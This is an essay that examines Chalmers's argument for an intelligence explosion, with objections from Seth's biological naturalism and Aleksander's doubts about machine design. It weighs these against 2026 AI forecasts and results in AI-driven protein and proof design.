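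Seth then proposes a reason why life might matter. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting wrong guesses. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to keep conditions such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while sights mostly seem to be located in space. Staying alive also depends on single cells constantly rebuilding the materials they are made of. He connects perception, bodily regulation and cells through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms hold off disorder, and suggests that the processes behind conscious experience can't be separated from a body that is maintaining itself.

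*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes or summarises several of the many replies to Seth's article. Leonard Dung observes that Seth needs a feature that consciousness requires and only living things can have, and argues that Seth never shows that consciousness requires any of his candidates. Matthias Michel notes that bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that our bodies keep regulating themselves under general anaesthesia. Seth can answer part of this, because he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, and unconscious living things don't contradict that. But they leave him without evidence that self-maintenance makes the difference.

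Other critics question whether the features belong only to living things. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain and rebuild itself in the relevant sense. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers biological naturalism indispensable to the study of AI consciousness but thinks most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), though sympathetic, calls Seth's reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn" in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*. Seth admits that his case may be "wrong altogether".

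The replies make the positive account look weak. Seth's negative point is stronger, because Chalmers's thought experiment assumes that perfect substitutes for neurons are possible, and nobody has shown that they are.

### If consciousness is biological

If Seth is right, Chalmers's 2012 reply to Greenfield fails, at least for emulations on ordinary computers, because the emulated doctor would not understand her patients in the sense that requires consciousness. Uploading would also fail to provide much of what Chalmers hopes for, since he accepts that nobody could consciously survive as an upload if consciousness is essentially biological.

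Chalmers would keep the conclusion he argued for in 2010. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may count as the real thing. An unconscious emulation could still match the doctor's diagnoses, and more capable machines could still follow. Seth also suggests, more speculatively and separately from his main case about consciousness, that some biological forms of intelligence may always be impossible to simulate. If so, machines would fall short in behaviour as well, and Chalmers's conclusion would be in doubt even under his own definition of intelligence.

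Chalmers also mentions that genuine understanding might require a body and an environment, whether or not it requires consciousness. He replies, without relying on the neuron-replacement argument, that engineers could give the AI a robot body or simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power.

Biological naturalism also would not rule out every artificial system that understands as Greenfield thinks we do. Seth allows that a machine could be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense, and he doesn't insist that it be made of carbon compounds. Engineers might build such a machine one day, but the emulation argument would give no reason to expect that they will, because a program that simulates a living brain is not alive.

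## Aleksander's doubt that we know enough to design a mind

Igor Aleksander doubts that anyone yet knows enough to design a mind, but he does not share Greenfield's suspicion that a machine would leave out something essential to the brain. The Imperial student newspaper Felix, in *There’s no need to fear robots* (2011), quotes him as calling the brain "a physical, chemical and electrical device" in a lecture, which engineers can therefore study with their own tools. In his book *Impossible Minds* (2014), he tries to explain how networks of neurons produce consciousness. His Imperial College London staff profile, *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander, FREng*, describes work on design strategies for machines that might benefit from being conscious. He therefore has no obvious reason to reject step (i) of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine.

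In his 2012 commentary, *Design and the Singularity: The Philosopher's Stone of AI?*, Aleksander argues that designing something is itself an intelligent act, and that nobody can yet transfer this act to a program because nobody has analysed it in general. The title refers to the stone that alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. A program that could design anything would be nearly as valuable to believers in an intelligence explosion, since each machine in the sequence has to design the next.

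Aleksander's conclusion follows if programmers must understand an ability before they can give it to a machine. Engineers can leave a bridge's stress calculations to a computer because they know exactly what those calculations involve. They have no comparable account of how a good designer sees that a ferry would serve the town better, or decides which requirement to drop when two conflict.

Chalmers takes Aleksander to be claiming not only that human-level AI is far off, but also that we would need complete self-knowledge before we could design a mind better than ours. This would include a complete cognitive psychology, meaning a full theory of how human minds work. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), the article behind Chalmers's argument, Good took the milder view that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or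 both.

It is easy to accept that designing a mind requires more knowledge than we have, but much harder to defend the claim that it requires complete knowledge. Engineers often improve machines they only partly understand. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of what limits such engines until 1824.

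### Which premise is at risk

Awret reads Aleksander's commentary as an objection to the step from AI+ to AI++. He also reports Aleksander's view that people will not, in the foreseeable future, design machines that design machines as well as we do. Awret's and Chalmers's summaries together contain four claims, which challenge different premises.

| Claim | Who reports it | Premise it threatens |
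|---|---|---|
| Existing AI shows that human-level AI is far off | Chalmers | Equivalence |
| Exceeding human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge | Chalmers | Extension |
| We will not soon design machines that design as well as we do | Awret | Mainly extension |
| Gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design | Awret | Amplification |

The claim about diminishing returns challenges what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent again, and intelligence passes 100 times the human level within 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more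 than about 21% above the human level.

These sums make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages are meaningful. Chalmers assumes that such a scale exists, but admits that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our ordinary sense of how much more intelligent one system is than another.

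Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he points out that small differences between human designers can have huge effects. Alan Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a modest advantage can matter enormously once, but not that the next advantage of the same size would matter as much. The early computers were also far less intelligent than Turing.

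Chalmers's argument from speed is a better answer. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. It would be many levels beyond us even if its algorithms were close to the best possible. This argument doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, but it assumes that thinking is the slow part of the work. The Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists could have sped that up only so much.

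The dispute is still open. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth that lack enough support, and includes Chalmers's 2010 article among the defences that fail to overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of possible intelligences, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on them. If Awret is right, Aleksander had at least raised the subject, and Chalmers doesn't answer it in his paragraph on Aleksander.

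Even severe diminishing returns would not affect the equivalence premise, because machines could reach the human level, and even pass the most intelligent human, before progress faded. Aleksander's doubt that machines can design as well as we do applies earlier in the sequence, but it need not rule out human-level AI either. Chalmers defines AI by the average human, who can't design an AI. A machine more intelligent than any human, however, should be able to match human engineers if intelligence includes the ability to design. So this doubt counts mainly against the step from AI to AI+.

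### Surpassing a mind without understanding it

Chalmers responds to the objection that we need self-knowledge to design a mind. He says brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theory, and the theory could come later, once researchers can easily experiment on the emulation. He adds that machine learning and artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, which would make self-knowledge unnecessary.

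Emulation is a poor answer to Aleksander's objection because, as Chalmers himself states it, the objection concerns systems *above* the human level, and a copied brain is only at that level. The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He argues that if anyone builds AI, they will either use such a method or soon find one. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same limitation, because making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+".

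His case then depends on what researchers could do with an emulation. They could save it, alter one connection, repeat a test and restore the original, none of which is possible with a living brain. They could also emulate researchers and run them on fast hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an emulated researcher would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, but a large group of such researchers might well discover how to improve their own design.

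That is a plausible route to AI+, but Aleksander would still be partly right, because the emulated researchers would probably get there by learning how minds work. They would not need a complete theory, since they might find a useful change by trial and error before anyone could explain it. The extension premise requires only a small, finite improvement to get from AI to AI+, as Chalmers replied when McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit.

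Chalmers has a much stronger answer in machine learning. Engineers choose a system's general structure, its training material or tasks, and a way to score its results. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal settings to raise the score, and nobody has to know how the finished system works. Aleksander knew this family of methods well because he had built a neural system for recognising patterns.

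Learning also looks extendible. Chalmers expected that anyone who produced AI through learning could soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Engineers made these gains without a complete psychology, or even a full account of how their own systems work.

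Aleksander could still reply that training only changes what people have to understand. Someone has to score the machine's designs, which is hard when nobody can say in general what makes a design good. This is a better objection than the demand for complete self-knowledge, and it implies that machines will learn to design first where success is easy to check. But it raises a smaller obstacle, because people can often recognise a good design without being able to define one, and engineers can train a system on those judgements. Natural selection produced human designers without any judge, through differences in survival and reproduction, although it took an extremely long time.

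### How far off human-level AI looked, and looks now

Aleksander had good reason to distrust predictions of imminent AI. Felix reports that in 1983 the computer scientist Ed Fredkin suggested on the BBC's *Horizon* that within eight years computers would be powerful enough to keep humans as pets. In 2010 Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. He thought these failures should make people revise their expectations significantly.

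Chalmers replied to Aleksander that the gap between existing AI and human-level AI may count against predictions of years, and perhaps of decades, but does little to discredit a prediction of centuries. He is right, because the size of the gap is little help in predicting when it will close unless one also knows the rate of progress, which was very hard to judge in 2012. But his reply is strong mainly because the time frame is so loose, and it gives no positive reason to think that the gap will close.

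Two sets of forecasts from 2026 give some idea of how expectations have changed. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June, based on a poll from April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

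| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Surprising before 2040; somewhat over 50% likely before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% likely before 2028 |
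| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050; median superforecaster 2047 |

The two groups' forecasts differ by about twenty years partly because they were forecasting different things. The Institute's milestone requires success in *every* such occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay it for years after machines had taken over AI research. Its panel also answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of the following months. The Institute asked for a date assuming the milestone arrives this century, so its medians are not evidence about whether it will.

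All these milestones demand more than average human ability, at least in the fields they cover. If the AI Futures Project is right, Chalmers was too cautious by more than a decade, and Aleksander's "foreseeable future" lasted about fifteen years. If the Institute's medians are right, Chalmers could still be right to expect nothing before 2040, though human-level AI in his sense might arrive well before the Institute's more demanding milestone. Aleksander could fairly say that a date 35 years after his commentary was not foreseeable when he wrote it. Neither forecast does much to support his objection to Chalmers's premise, because the premise allows centuries.

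The AI Futures Project makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown. In Chalmers's terms, such a slowdown would be a motivational defeater, so it would make the forecast date wrong without making the equivalence premise false.

### What machines can already design

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Proteins are usually designed with specialised biology models, but GPT-6 is a general-purpose system that designed them by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, for each of the five targets tested, some proteins based on designs by one version, GPT-6.2, showed evidence of binding. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

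An 11% success rate can be enough because a laboratory can test many candidates. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of twenty would contain at least one success about nine times in ten. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, but a general-purpose program did a substantial part of a difficult design job.

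Aleksander may still be right that nobody has analysed design in general. But OpenAI got working proteins without such an analysis, so he was wrong to infer that programs cannot design until someone provides one.

The protein work fits the prediction that machines will learn to design where success is easy to check, since a laboratory test shows whether a protein binds. Software is often easy to check too. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take volunteers years. A program can compare the result with the original game, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026).

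Work can be easy to check without being routine. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. A proof checker can confirm each step of such a proof, but it can't suggest what to try. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

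A defender of Aleksander could say that general design is a further task. An architect often has a client who doesn't know what they want, a budget that rules out the obvious answer and no decisive test of whether the building is a success. Results in proteins and proofs don't show that a machine can handle all of that. But few human designers are that general either. A protein chemist can't usually design a bridge, and a single program that designs proteins and also writes software already has an unusually wide range. The remaining work looks similar in kind, though its results are harder to score.

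Aleksander (2017) later made a different distinction in *Partners of Humans*, between the "algorithmic" tasks open to machines and the "life-need" tasks open to conscious human beings. He argues that predictions of serious threats to humanity confuse the two. He had used a similar idea in his 2011 lecture, giving the example of a packaging robot that, if it is always plugged in, has everything it needs and no reason to revolt.

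This argument is about what machines would want, and it leaves open what they could design. A robot with no needs might still design a better robot if its owner told it to. So unless designing AI is a life-need task, the distinction doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The distinction would matter more if people stopped giving the instructions, because machines with no interest in building successors might then stop building them.

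The design task that matters for Chalmers's later premises is AI research. The AI Futures Project bases its early dates mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of the recent growth in what models can do. That suggests cleverer designers could achieve a great deal. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a cleverer designer may still have to wait for computers to test its ideas. That wait could produce the diminishing returns that Awret finds in Aleksander's argument.

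Current speed-ups come from people and machines working together, so they can't show whether gains would continue from one generation of machine designers to the next. If AI becomes able to replace the best researchers, laboratories could test this by giving each generation the same computing power and measuring how much it improves on its predecessor. Steady gains of 10% would support the proportionality thesis, while gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% would support Aleksander's view.
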